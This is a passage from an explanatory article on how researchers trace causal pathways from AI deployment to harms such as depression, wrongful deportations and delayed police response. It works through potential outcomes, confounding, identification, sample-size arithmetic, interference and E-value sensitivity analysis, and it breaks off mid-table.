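# Identifying causal pathways from AI deployment to social and physical harms

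## What does it mean to say that deploying AI caused a harm?

Deploying an AI system means making it available for real use. Journalists, researchers and courts have linked chatbots, driver-assistance software and automated decision tools to depression, lost jobs, false beliefs, car crashes and wrongful arrests. Each of these charges implies that the harm would have been absent or smaller if nobody had deployed the system. A causal pathway is the chain of steps by which a deployment changes an outcome. Researchers who study these pathways borrow most of their tools from epidemiology, statistics and economics, which have long been used to study the effects of drugs, school programmes and laws.

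*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people, in which 32.0% of daily AI users had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in a sample that large. But the gap doesn't show that chatbots cause depression, because, as Perlis and colleagues point out, depressed people may use AI more.

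### Potential outcomes

Imagine one person, Anna, and one outcome, Y, which is 1 if she is depressed at the end of the year and 0 if she isn't. Write Y(1) for her outcome if she uses a chatbot daily that year, and Y(0) for her outcome if she doesn't. These are her potential outcomes, and the causal effect of the chatbot on Anna is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

If it equals 1, the chatbot caused her depression. If it equals −1, the chatbot prevented it. If it equals 0, the chatbot made no difference, which includes the case where she would have been depressed either way.

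If Anna uses the chatbot, we can observe Y(1) but not Y(0), the counterfactual, because it never happens. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Asking Anna to stop for the following year doesn't solve it, because by then she is a year older and has used the chatbot for a year. Holland contrasts such cases with flicking a light switch, where people feel sure they have seen both outcomes, but only because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption is reasonable for most rooms, but it is much less reasonable to assume that a person's mood would have stayed the same without the chatbot.

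The statistical way out is to give up on Anna and ask about a population. The average causal effect is the mean of everyone's individual effects, and a difference of averages equals the average of the differences:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The right-hand side makes research possible because its two averages can come from different groups of people, provided the groups are alike in the ways that matter.

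### Averages, single cases and forecasts

Whether a deployment caused a particular harm is a different question from what it does on average. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), shows this with an imaginary population of 20 Greek gods, Zeus and his relatives, who may or may not receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them received one, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. A perfect trial in this family would find no average effect, even though the transplant would kill six of them, including Zeus, and save six others. Conversely, if chatbots did raise the average risk of depression, some users would have become depressed anyway, and the average effect can't identify them. For a single case, the relevant quantity is the probability of causation, which requires assumptions beyond those behind an average effect.

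Forecasting sometimes needs no causal knowledge. Daily AI use can help predict which adults are depressed, whichever way the influence runs. The direction matters when someone acts on the prediction. If depression leads to AI use and not the reverse, restricting AI will not reduce depression. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that automated decision systems, the software that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use to make predictions about individuals, can predict well without helping those individuals. One of its examples is Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students' success.

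### Which treatment, compared with what?

Researchers use "treatment" for anything whose effect they want to know, including a chatbot. Holland argues that a treatment has an effect only relative to an alternative. Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone states the dose, the duration and the comparison, and "the effect of AI" is much vaguer.

The treatment could be a company's release of a model, a person's access to it, a person's use of it, or one feature of its design. The estimated harm can differ widely depending on which is chosen, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people get access to a chatbot and 100 of them use it. Five of the 100 become depressed but would have stayed well if they had used no chatbot. Two of those five would have stayed well if the chatbot had not sent them reminders to come back. Assume also that access has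 no effect on people who never use the chatbot, and that all 100 users would have used an equally harmful rival product if this one had been unavailable.

| Treatment | Alternative | Extra cases | Effect on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The 100 users use no chatbot | 5 in 100 | 5 percentage points |
| Access | The 1,000 have no access to any chatbot | 5 in 1,000 | 0.5 points |
| Release | The company withholds its model; the rival stays on sale | 0 in 1,000 | 0 |
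| Design feature | The 100 users get the same chatbot without reminders | 2 in 100 | 2 points |

All four rows describe the same world, so a company and a doctor could both be truthful if the company reported that its release harmed nobody and the doctor reported that the product harmed five people.

The gap between access and use also appears in real trials. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so the study could measure the effect of access to the tool but could show very little about the effect of following its advice. The alternative to deployment needs to be defined just as carefully, because an office without a predictive model typically uses manual rules to decide who has priority, and those rules have their own faults.

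Even "use" of AI can refer to several different treatments. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, how often students used AI was not associated with depressive symptoms after adjustment for their other characteristics. But searching for information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms, and chatting for companionship with slightly more. These associations are small and may not be causal, but they give reason to doubt that an hour of use is the same treatment for everyone.

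### The steps from release to harm

A pathway to harm from a companion chatbot, a program for personal conversation, might begin when a company releases it. Access depends on price, language, age checks and whether a person's school blocks the site. Some people with access use the chatbot, and some users then change their behaviour: they talk to it past midnight, sleep less and see less of their friends. A few become depressed from the lost sleep and company, which is individual harm. Population-wide harm would be a higher rate of depression across a whole age group, for example. The total increase in cases may differ from the number of users who become depressed, because users who withdraw also leave some friends with less company.

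Each step has causes besides AI, and much of causal analysis is working out how these causes relate to the pathway. A *confounder* influences both AI use and the outcome. For example, a past episode of depression can make someone more likely both to talk to a chatbot at night and to be depressed next year. A *mediator* is a step on the pathway between use and outcome, such as lost sleep in this example. An *effect modifier* makes the effect larger or smaller. Nightly conversations might have no effect on most adults but seriously harm someone with a history of psychosis. A *collider* is a variable that two others influence, such as admission to a clinic that takes people for heavy chatbot use or for depression.

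An analyst estimating whether heavy chatbot use causes depression has to treat psychiatric history, sleep and clinic attendance differently. Comparing people with the same psychiatric history removes the distortion that history creates. Comparing people who sleep equally badly removes part of the effect, because heavy use causes depression partly by disrupting sleep. Looking only at the clinic's patients creates an association that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 200 are heavy users and 200 are depressed, with no connection between the two, so that 40 are both. The clinic admits the 360 who are heavy users, depressed or both. Among these patients, 40 of the 200 heavy users are depressed, compared with all 160 of the others, so heavy use would appear to protect against depression.

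*Relative risk* is the probability of an outcome among users divided by the probability among non-users. If we count everyone below daily use as a non-user, the relative risk in the American survey is 32.0 / 25.9, or about 1.24. The ratio alone is a poor guide to the amount of harm. In an example from Hernán and Robins, a risk rises from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. The relative risk is 3, but among 100 million people that means 200 extra cases. For depression, which is far more common, a relative risk of 1.24 would mean about six million extra cases among 100 million daily users, if the whole association were causal.

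### Seeing use and setting use

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for what would happen if people's AI use were changed. P(Y | use) is the probability of the outcome among people who happen to use AI daily. P(Y | do(use)) is the probability of the outcome if everyone were made to use AI daily, regardless of their inclinations. In terms of potential outcomes, P(Y = 1 | do(use)) is the share of the whole population for whom Y(1) = 1, where Y(1) is a person's outcome under daily use.

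It is easy to invent a world in which AI has no effect on depression at all and the survey still comes out as it did. Let half of the people with a history of depression be depressed now, and a fifth of the people without one, whether or not they use AI. Let 40% of daily users have such a history, and 20% of everyone else. Then the rates of depression are:

- daily users: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32
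- everyone else: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

Setting everybody's use to daily would not change anyone's history of depression. If one adult in ten was a daily user to begin with, 22% of the population has such a history, so P(Y | do(use)) is 0.22 × 0.5 + 0.78 × 0.2, or 26.6%. The probability is the same if everybody's use is set to zero. The causal relative risk is therefore exactly 1, although the observed relative risk is about 1.23.

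Both calculations average the same depression rates and differ only in the weights. With h standing for history:

P(Y | use) = Σ P(Y | use, h) × P(h | use)

P(Y | do(use)) = Σ P(Y | use, h) × P(h)

The first line weights each history by how common it is among users, and the second by how common it is in the whole population. The second line is correct only if history is the only confounder or h also includes all the others.

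### Identification

None of this is evidence that the true effect is zero. If there were no confounding and daily AI use pushed six people in a hundred into depression, we would see the same 32% and 26%. Different causal effects fit the same data, so the data don't identify the effect. Identifying it means showing that the available data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value.

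A survey of two million people would estimate the same two percentages more precisely, but both worlds would still fit them. Hernán and Robins separate this problem from random error by asking what a researcher could learn from a study of effectively infinite size. In their example of Zeus's family, 7 of the 13 members who received a transplant died, as did 3 of the 7 who didn't. With so few people, the estimate of risk among the treated is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.81. If there were a billion copies of each relative, the interval would narrow around 7/13. Comparing that with 3/7 would still suggest that the transplant raised the risk of death by 11 percentage points, when its average effect is zero. The interval covers only random error, so it understates the real uncertainty more as the study grows.

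The causal effect of using an AI system can be identified if three conditions hold. Users and non-users must be exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same risk under the same treatment. Every relevant kind of person must have some chance of using the system and some chance of not using it. And the treatment must be defined precisely enough that Y(1), the outcome if a person uses the system, has a clear meaning. Assigning use by coin flip makes the groups exchangeable, because the assignment doesn't depend on characteristics such as psychiatric history. Without random assignment, a researcher has to argue that adjusting for the measured confounders is enough, and the data alone can't show whether it is.

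### Pathways through institutions

When an AI model contributes to someone's injury, other people are usually involved in the events between the two. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. It traces the events that lead from deployment to harm, which CSET calls the "chain of harm", and identifies six mechanisms. Three involve intentional harm, through systems that developers build to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, or attacks on them. The other three involve unintentional harm, through AI failures, failures of human oversight, or "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where it is deployed.

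AI failure was the most common mechanism in a random sample of 200 incidents, with 89 cases. The database is useful here for showing what the steps of real pathways look like, but this count can't be used to estimate how often AI fails or how much harm it causes. As Hoffmann acknowledges, the database depends on journalism and so favours whatever attracts attention. It also leaves out harms that don't occur as separate events, and it has no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to an AI system.

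One of the cases concerns an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid. They invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government used the resulting list to cancel visas and begin deportations. The software was clearly faulty, but the reviewers' judgement was a mediator between its flags and the harm, because nobody would have lost a visa if the reviewers had rejected those flags.

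Sometimes the people between a system's output and the harm can hardly intervene. NarxCare scores American patients for their risk of opioid misuse. Its maker presents the score as information for doctors, not a decision, but many states require doctors to consult it, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. According to Hoffmann, doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score and prescribe less, even to patients in real pain. The same score might well do less harm in a state without those laws, which would make the law an effect modifier.

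Chicago police deployed ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire. A 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. Officers then took longer to set off for emergency calls and to arrive, and were less likely to make an arrest. This could happen even if the system made no detection errors, and the callers who waited longer had never used it.

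## Why are the effects of AI deployment hard to isolate?

The conditions for identification are much harder to meet for a chatbot than for a new medicine. A medicine usually has a fixed formula, doctors record who takes it, and many similar patients go without it for years. A chatbot may reach most of the world on the same day and change a month later, and only the company that runs it has a good record of its use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and ethics about studies with human participants, reports that evidence of harm at scale, confirmed in such studies, is still lacking. One interviewee said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

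### Few people remain unexposed

If a company released a chatbot in one region a year before another, researchers could use the second region to estimate what would have happened in the first without it. They lose that comparison when the chatbot is released worldwide at nearly the same time. They can still compare people who choose to use the chatbot with people who don't, but the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. They can also compare the same population before and after the release, but they risk attributing the effects of other changes during that period to the chatbot.

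Liu and colleagues give the example of New Jersey, which in 2017 began using an algorithmic risk score to guide judges' decisions about pretrial detention. Such detention has since fallen by 67%. But these tools often arrive with other reforms, including changes in how prosecutors work, so it is hard to say how much of a fall like this is due to the software. A worldwide release has the same problem on a larger scale. Any trend that began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 coincides with higher interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic.

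Even in an experiment, people assigned to work without AI may still be exposed to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, discusses this problem in uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. The control group can typically use the internet but not AI, yet search engines now include AI and return some AI-written pages. Participants can also ask a commercial chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug outside the trial. If some of the control group gets help from AI, the measured uplift will tend to be smaller than the true uplift.

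### The product changes, and some harms come late

A company can update its model halfway through a study without telling the researchers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments with AI, lists this among the threats to a trial's validity. Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of some harm by 20% for six months, and then an update removes the effect. A year-long study would find a rise of about 10%, which is wrong for both versions and useless for predicting the following year's risk. The guidelines recommend keeping the same version throughout the study, but the public may be using a different one by the time the results are out.

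Harms that develop slowly are even harder to isolate. If chatbots make some people lonelier or less skilled, this may take years to show, and an experiment that tests people straight after a two-hour session can't detect it. A study long enough to detect it would span several generations of models, so its estimate would combine the effects of products that are mostly no longer on sale.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) discusses this mismatch of speeds for digital technology in general. A University of Cambridge summary calls the problem they diagnose a "failing cycle", in which research on harms moves too slowly for governments and society to hold technology companies to account.

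### People adapt

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into another problem when it tried to repeat one of its own experiments. In the first half of 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks chosen by experienced software developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second experiment, begun in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more).

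METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, and another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks for which AI made the most difference, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

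A study of harm could fail in the same way as this productivity experiment. If researchers asked users of a companion chatbot to give it up for a month, the most attached users might refuse, and the researchers would learn little about the people with the most at stake.

Institutions adapt to AI, which changes what "without AI" means. A student who gives up chatbots today may still face coursework that teachers have redesigned because other students use them. Her results show how a student does without chatbots while others use them, which may be quite different from how she would have done if no company had released one. Researchers who run trials also face this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises interviews by Paskov and colleagues with 16 of these researchers, who repeatedly described difficulties with shifting user baselines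 and rapidly evolving models.

### Who used what?

Many studies collect very little information about how much their participants use AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, classified anyone who reported using a chatbot in the past 12 months as an adopter. This is a sensible measure of adoption, but it would be a very crude measure of exposure to a possible harm, because it groups a person who tried a chatbot once with a person who talks to one every night. The survey also asked users how often they used chatbots for six purposes, but these answers were self-reported too.

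Research on students also relies heavily on self-reports. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) finds that earlier studies of educational chatbots mostly used small samples and self-reports. Even a Swedish survey of 5,894 students had no objective measure of use. Self-reports may also be biased, since some people exaggerate their use to seem up to date and others understate it for fear of seeming dependent.

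Company logs can show differences in use that such measures miss. In the field experiment reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba gave some of its customer-service agents an AI assistant. The logs show that 17.9% of these agents never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Agents who were newer to the job or had lower customer ratings tended to use it more. A questionnaire that recorded only whether an agent had the assistant would have missed these differences. Outsiders can rarely do this analysis because the logs belong to the companies.

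### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

Suppose nonetheless that researchers find two comparable groups, one that uses AI and one that doesn't, and want to know whether AI raises the rate of a rare outcome. Let the outcome affect 14 people per 100,000 each year, which is roughly the rate of suicide in the United States, and suppose AI raises it by 10%, to 15.4. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

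n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the probability of the outcome without AI, 0.00014, and p₁ is the probability with it, 0.000154. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to raise a false alarm, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the study's power, the probability that it will detect the effect if the effect is real, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. This gives:

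n = 7.85 × 0.000294 / 0.000014² ≈ 11.8 million

So the study needs about 11.8 million people in each group, followed for a year. We would expect about 1,652 cases without AI and 1,817 with it, a difference of 165. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 59 in either direction, so 165 is just large enough to detect reliably. Common outcomes require far fewer people. By the same formula, about 4,600 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% rise in moderate depression from the 25.9% that Perlis and colleagues found among people who weren't daily AI users.

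A rise this hard to detect can still matter a great deal. Among 100 million users it would mean 1,400 extra cases a year.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI, which would raise the study's required size to about 20 million people per group. Testing whether the effect is larger for some people, such as those with a prior illness, takes roughly four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself.

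Now add poor measurement of use. Suppose that only 60% of the "exposed" group really use AI, and that 40% of the "unexposed" group use it too. This could happen because people misreport their use, because people with access ignore the product, or because the control group finds it elsewhere. Assume that users in both groups have the same underlying risk and that AI adds 1.4 cases per 100,000 users. The rates are then:

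- "exposed": 14 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 14.84 per 100,000
- "unexposed": 14 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 14.56 per 100,000

The difference is 0.28 instead of 1.4, a fifth of the true effect. Because the formula squares the difference, the required sample grows by a factor of 25, to about 294 million people per group. Together, the two groups would be larger than the population of the United States. If the researchers used only 11.8 million people per group, they would detect the effect less than one time in ten, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence that the product was safe.

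Anything else that shrinks the visible effect by some factor increases the required sample by the square of that factor. If only half of the rise appears before the study ends, the required sample quadruples.

### When one person's use changes another's outcome

So far we have assumed that each person's outcome depends only on their own AI use. Statisticians combine this with the requirement that the treatment be the same for everyone, and call the result the stable unit treatment value assumption. The assumption fails when one person's AI use changes other people's outcomes, which is called interference.

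Suppose 100 equally qualified applicants compete for ten jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Researchers give half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Those applicants' chance rises to 15%, and the others' falls to 5%, because there are still only ten jobs. The researchers report a gain of 10 percentage points. That is the correct difference between the two groups, but half of it comes from harm to the control group. If all 100 applicants had the tool, each would again have a 10% chance.

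The measured gain also depends on how many people already have the tool. The figures in the example fit a simple rule: an applicant with the tool is three times as likely to be hired as a competitor without it. Under that rule the results would be:

| Applicants with the tool | Chance with it | Chance without it | Measured gain | Total hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 10% | – | 10 |
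| 10 | 25% | 8.3% | 16.7 points | 10 |
| 50 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 10 |
| 90 | 10.7% | 3.6% | 7.1 points | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | – | – | 10 |

A trial conducted early, when few people have the tool, would give the most impressive result, but none of these trials would show that the total number of people hired never changes.

The notation Y(1) and Y(0) is too simple for this situation, because an applicant's prospects depend on her own use and on everyone else's. Write Y(a, s) for her chance of a job, where a is 1 if she has the tool and 0 if she doesn't, and s is the share of all applicants who have it. The trial estimates:

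Y(1, 50%) − Y(0, 50%) = 15% − 5% = 10 points

The effect of giving the tool to everyone, compared with giving it to nobody, is:

Y(1, 100%) − Y(0, 0%) = 10% − 10% = 0

The effects of AI on individuals can't always be added up, because one person's use of a tool can change other people's outcomes. If a tool raises one applicant's chance of being hired by ten percentage points, adding up that effect across 100 applicants predicts ten extra hires, even if they are all competing for the same ten jobs. A trial can also understate a tool's benefit if employees who have it share its output with colleagues in the control group. Researchers can sometimes avoid these errors by assigning whole teams or towns to a treatment instead of individuals, provided that little spills over between groups. For a product that affects a national job market or an election, the smallest self-contained group may be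 a whole country.

Interference may also be relevant to a dispute about social media. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that observational studies often find worrying associations with mental health and polarisation, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviewers often trust the trials more and conclude that the concerns are overstated. Confounding could inflate the associations. But a trial in which a few hundred people give up social media leaves their friends, schools and newspapers unchanged, so it can't measure harm that comes from a whole society's use. The gap between the two kinds of study doesn't by itself show which is closer to the truth.

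The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats assessing societal impacts as central and very difficult. AI deployments can interact with existing social, economic and political structures and create risks that tests of a single system miss. According to the document, insurers' methods work well for harms with a price but can fail to capture risks that interact with each other or stem from systemic factors that are hard to quantify. When researchers met in Singapore again in May 2026, they described the downstream consequences of AI as diffuse and systemic, and therefore fundamentally hard to characterise with high confidence.

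These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the two examples above illustrate them. The 1,400 extra cases among 100 million users are diffuse, so no doctor or town would see enough of them to notice the increase. The job applicants' problem is systemic, since even a perfect test of the tool would not measure the number of vacancies.

### What better data would fix

If AI companies gave independent researchers their usage logs, with privacy safeguards, and let them link the logs to health records, misclassified use would largely cease to be an obstacle. In the example above, the required sample would fall from 294 million people per group back to 11.8 million, which is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers could also see which version of the model each person used and when, and so estimate the effects of different versions separately. They would need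 logs from more than one company, because someone who appears to have stopped using AI may have switched to a rival product.

In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) review research on how internet technologies affect young people's mental health. They argue that the best way to prepare for the coming wave of studies on AI and children is to identify the recurring shortcomings of that research and address them in advance. Measurements of people's health and habits from before an AI system is released are especially valuable, because no one can collect them afterwards.

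Other obstacles would remain even with perfect logs. The logs would show what users did and how people and institutions adapted, but not what would have happened without the product. After a worldwide release, there would be no unexposed population to compare against. A two-year study would also still miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

More data would only partly solve the problem of interference. Data on who works or competes with whom would help researchers find the people affected by someone else's AI use. But complete records of the 100 applicants would still show only that 15% of one half and 5% of the other got jobs. To predict that universal adoption would not change the number hired, an analyst would also have to know that employers will hire ten people however good the applications are.

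## How do social factors distort the link between AI use and harm?

Loneliness, job loss and past psychiatric illness may all confound the link between chatbot use and depression. For example, the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the source of the 32.0% and 25.9% used so far, couldn't rule out such factors despite careful analysis.

### What the survey measured

The data came from an online survey run from 20 April to 27 May 2025. Participants volunteered through commercial panels rather than being drawn at random, so this was a nonprobability sample, and nobody can calculate how many people declined. Perlis and colleagues used state quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the country in age, gender, education, race and region. Weights can't correct for traits that weren't measured. For example, people who join survey panels may be lonelier than people who don't.

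Daily AI users made up 10.3% of the sample, and about half of them used AI several times a day. The survey measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate depression.

Perlis and colleagues then adjusted for age, gender, education, household income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in urban, suburban or rural areas. After adjustment, daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression (odds ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Odds are the probability of having a condition divided by the probability of not having it, so a risk of 32.0% means odds of 0.47. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.35, so weighting and adjustment together changed the estimate only slightly.

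The link between AI use and depressive symptoms didn't get stronger with heavier use. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against a causal effect. Heavy social media use can't explain the link, since it was uncorrelated with AI use and adjusting for it didn't change the results.

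In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, a collection of comments for journalists, psychologist Chris Ferguson of Stetson University calls the correlations trivial and probably false. A difference of 1.08 points is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but small effects can add up to many cases in a large population. Ferguson's stronger objection is that people with depression tend to overestimate their use of technology. This kind of error can create a difference between groups, whereas random errors in reported use usually shrink one.

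### Age and type of use

The association varied with age. The odds ratio was 1.32 among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.54 among those aged 45 to 64, but there was no significant association among younger or older adults. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* (Lee, 2026), a commentary on the survey, suggests that work stress, caring duties and isolation in midlife may change how people use AI and how it affects them. This is plausible, but the survey included only 214 daily users aged 18 to 24 and 155 aged 65 or over, so it could easily have missed a real association in those groups.

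Personal use was associated with slightly higher depression scores (0.31 points), while use for work or school showed no significant association. Lee objects that "personal use" covers activities as different as solving practical problems, asking for life advice, and returning to a chatbot for company. He predicts that companionship will be more strongly linked to depression than practical use.

The Chinese student survey in *Beyond Frequency* gives this prediction little support. Its standardised coefficients for depressive symptoms were 0.060 for writing assistance and 0.057 for programming, compared with 0.039 for chat or companionship. All three are tiny. Students may well ask AI for help with essays and code when they have a lot of coursework, and that workload could cause depressive symptoms whether or not they use AI.

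Perlis and colleagues call their results "equally consistent with greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use", or with neither causing the other. They also say they can't rule out unmeasured confounders such as existing psychiatric diagnoses.

### A population in which chatbots do nothing

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, chatbots have no effect on depression. Of the 2,000 who are lonely, 40% use a chatbot daily and 30% are depressed. Among the other 8,000, both figures are 10%.

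| Group | Daily users | Depressed users | Non-users | Depressed non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely | 800 | 240 (30%) | 1,200 | 360 (30%) |
| Not lonely | 800 | 80 (10%) | 7,200 | 720 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 8,400 | 1,080 (12.9%) |

Depression is more common among users (20%) than non-users (12.9%) only because half of the users are lonely, compared with a seventh of the non-users. Among lonely people, users and non-users have the same rate of depression, and the same is true among people who aren't lonely.

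Adjusting for loneliness only works if the researchers can tell who is lonely. Suppose their questionnaire detects just half of the lonely people and counts the rest as not lonely. The "not lonely" group now contains 1,200 users, of whom 200 are depressed (16.7%), and 7,800 non-users, of whom 900 are depressed (11.5%). Even after the adjustment, most of the sample still shows a gap of about five points that chatbots did not cause.

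Perlis and colleagues didn't adjust for loneliness. Even without a measurement of it, we can ask how strong a confounder it would have to be to explain their result.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, give a formula for this. Let a be the ratio of the risk of depression with the confounder to the risk without it. Let b be how many times more common the confounder is among users than among non-users. If AI has no effect, the largest relative risk that the confounder can produce is:

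B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In the invented population, a is 30% / 10% = 3 and b is 50% / 14.3% = 3.5, so B is 10.5 / 5.5, or 1.91. The relative risk there was 1.56, so loneliness was more than strong enough to produce it.

The E-value is the answer when both ratios are equal. It is the smallest value that a and b can share if the confounder is to explain away an observed relative risk, RR. Setting a = b = E and B = RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives:

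E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The survey reported an odds ratio, which overstates the relative risk when an outcome is common. VanderWeele and Ding recommend taking its square root as an approximation. For an odds ratio of 1.30, that gives a relative risk of about 1.14 and an E-value of:

1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14) ≈ 1.54

A confounder could explain the whole association if, after the study's adjustments, it made depression 1.54 times as likely and was 1.54 times as common among daily users. If one ratio were smaller than 1.54, the other would have to be larger.

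The square root is a rough rule. If we start from the 25.9% risk among people who weren't daily users, 30% higher odds mean a risk of about 31.2%. The relative risk is then 1.21 and the E-value 1.70, which is still modest. For comparison, VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 7.2 for a study that linked formula feeding to infant deaths from respiratory infection.

There is no universal threshold for a large E-value. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends calculating it for both the estimate and the confidence limit nearest to no effect, and comparing it with known risk factors. The lower limit of the survey's odds ratio was 1.15, which gives an E-value of about 1.35. Differences of this size between users and non-users are common in the survey. For example, 21.4% of daily users had graduate degrees, compared with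 10.5% of everyone else, a ratio of about two.

Loneliness is linked strongly enough to mental health to be a plausible confounder. *Characterizing Loneliness and Health in US Adults*, an analysis of a 2024 national health survey, found serious psychological distress in 30.4% of adults who usually or always felt lonely and 2.4% of the rest. The ratio for moderate depression is probably much smaller, because moderate depression is far more common among people who aren't lonely. In the same survey, 23.7% of adults felt lonely at least sometimes. If that share held among people who don't use AI daily, and the ratio for moderate depression were 3, as in the invented population, about 34% of daily users would have to feel lonely at least sometimes for loneliness alone to produce a relative risk of 1.14. That is quite possible, but the E-value doesn't show whether it is true.

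The low E-value means that the survey is weak evidence for a causal effect. It doesn't mean that the effect is zero, or that a confounder strong enough to explain the result exists. The E-value also covers only confounding, so misreported AI use or the way people joined the panel could still distort the result. The calculation isn't much help if several important confounders are missing. VanderWeele and Mathur think that a reasonable estimate is probably impossible with three or four missing.

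### Does depression lead to AI use?

The survey's association between depression and daily AI use could also reflect reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use AI. About 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of everyone else. If depression led three in every hundred depressed people to start using AI daily, we would see the same association even if AI never harmed anyone. The survey can't distinguish reverse causation from harm because it asked about mood and AI use at the same time.

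Following people over time helps show whether isolation leads to chatbot use or the reverse. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, weak connection still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use didn't significantly predict weaker connection.

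So the evidence for reverse causation is somewhat more consistent than the evidence for harm, which depends on a single question about isolation. Both effects could exist, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. The order of events also doesn't prove causation. A slowly failing marriage, for example, might lead someone to start confiding in a chatbot in March and to report feeling isolated in July.

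### Confounding can also hide a harm

Confounding can make a real harm look smaller or even look like a benefit, although people usually raise it to argue that an apparent harm isn't real. In the American survey, 34.2% of daily AI users had household incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 18.3% of everyone else. If higher income protects people from depression, a comparison that ignores income will make AI look safer than it is.

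In another invented population of 5,000 well-off and 5,000 poorer people, the chatbot does cause harm, raising everyone's risk of depression by five percentage points.

| Group | Users | Depressed users | Non-users | Depressed non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-off | 2,000 | 300 (15%) | 3,000 | 300 (10%) |
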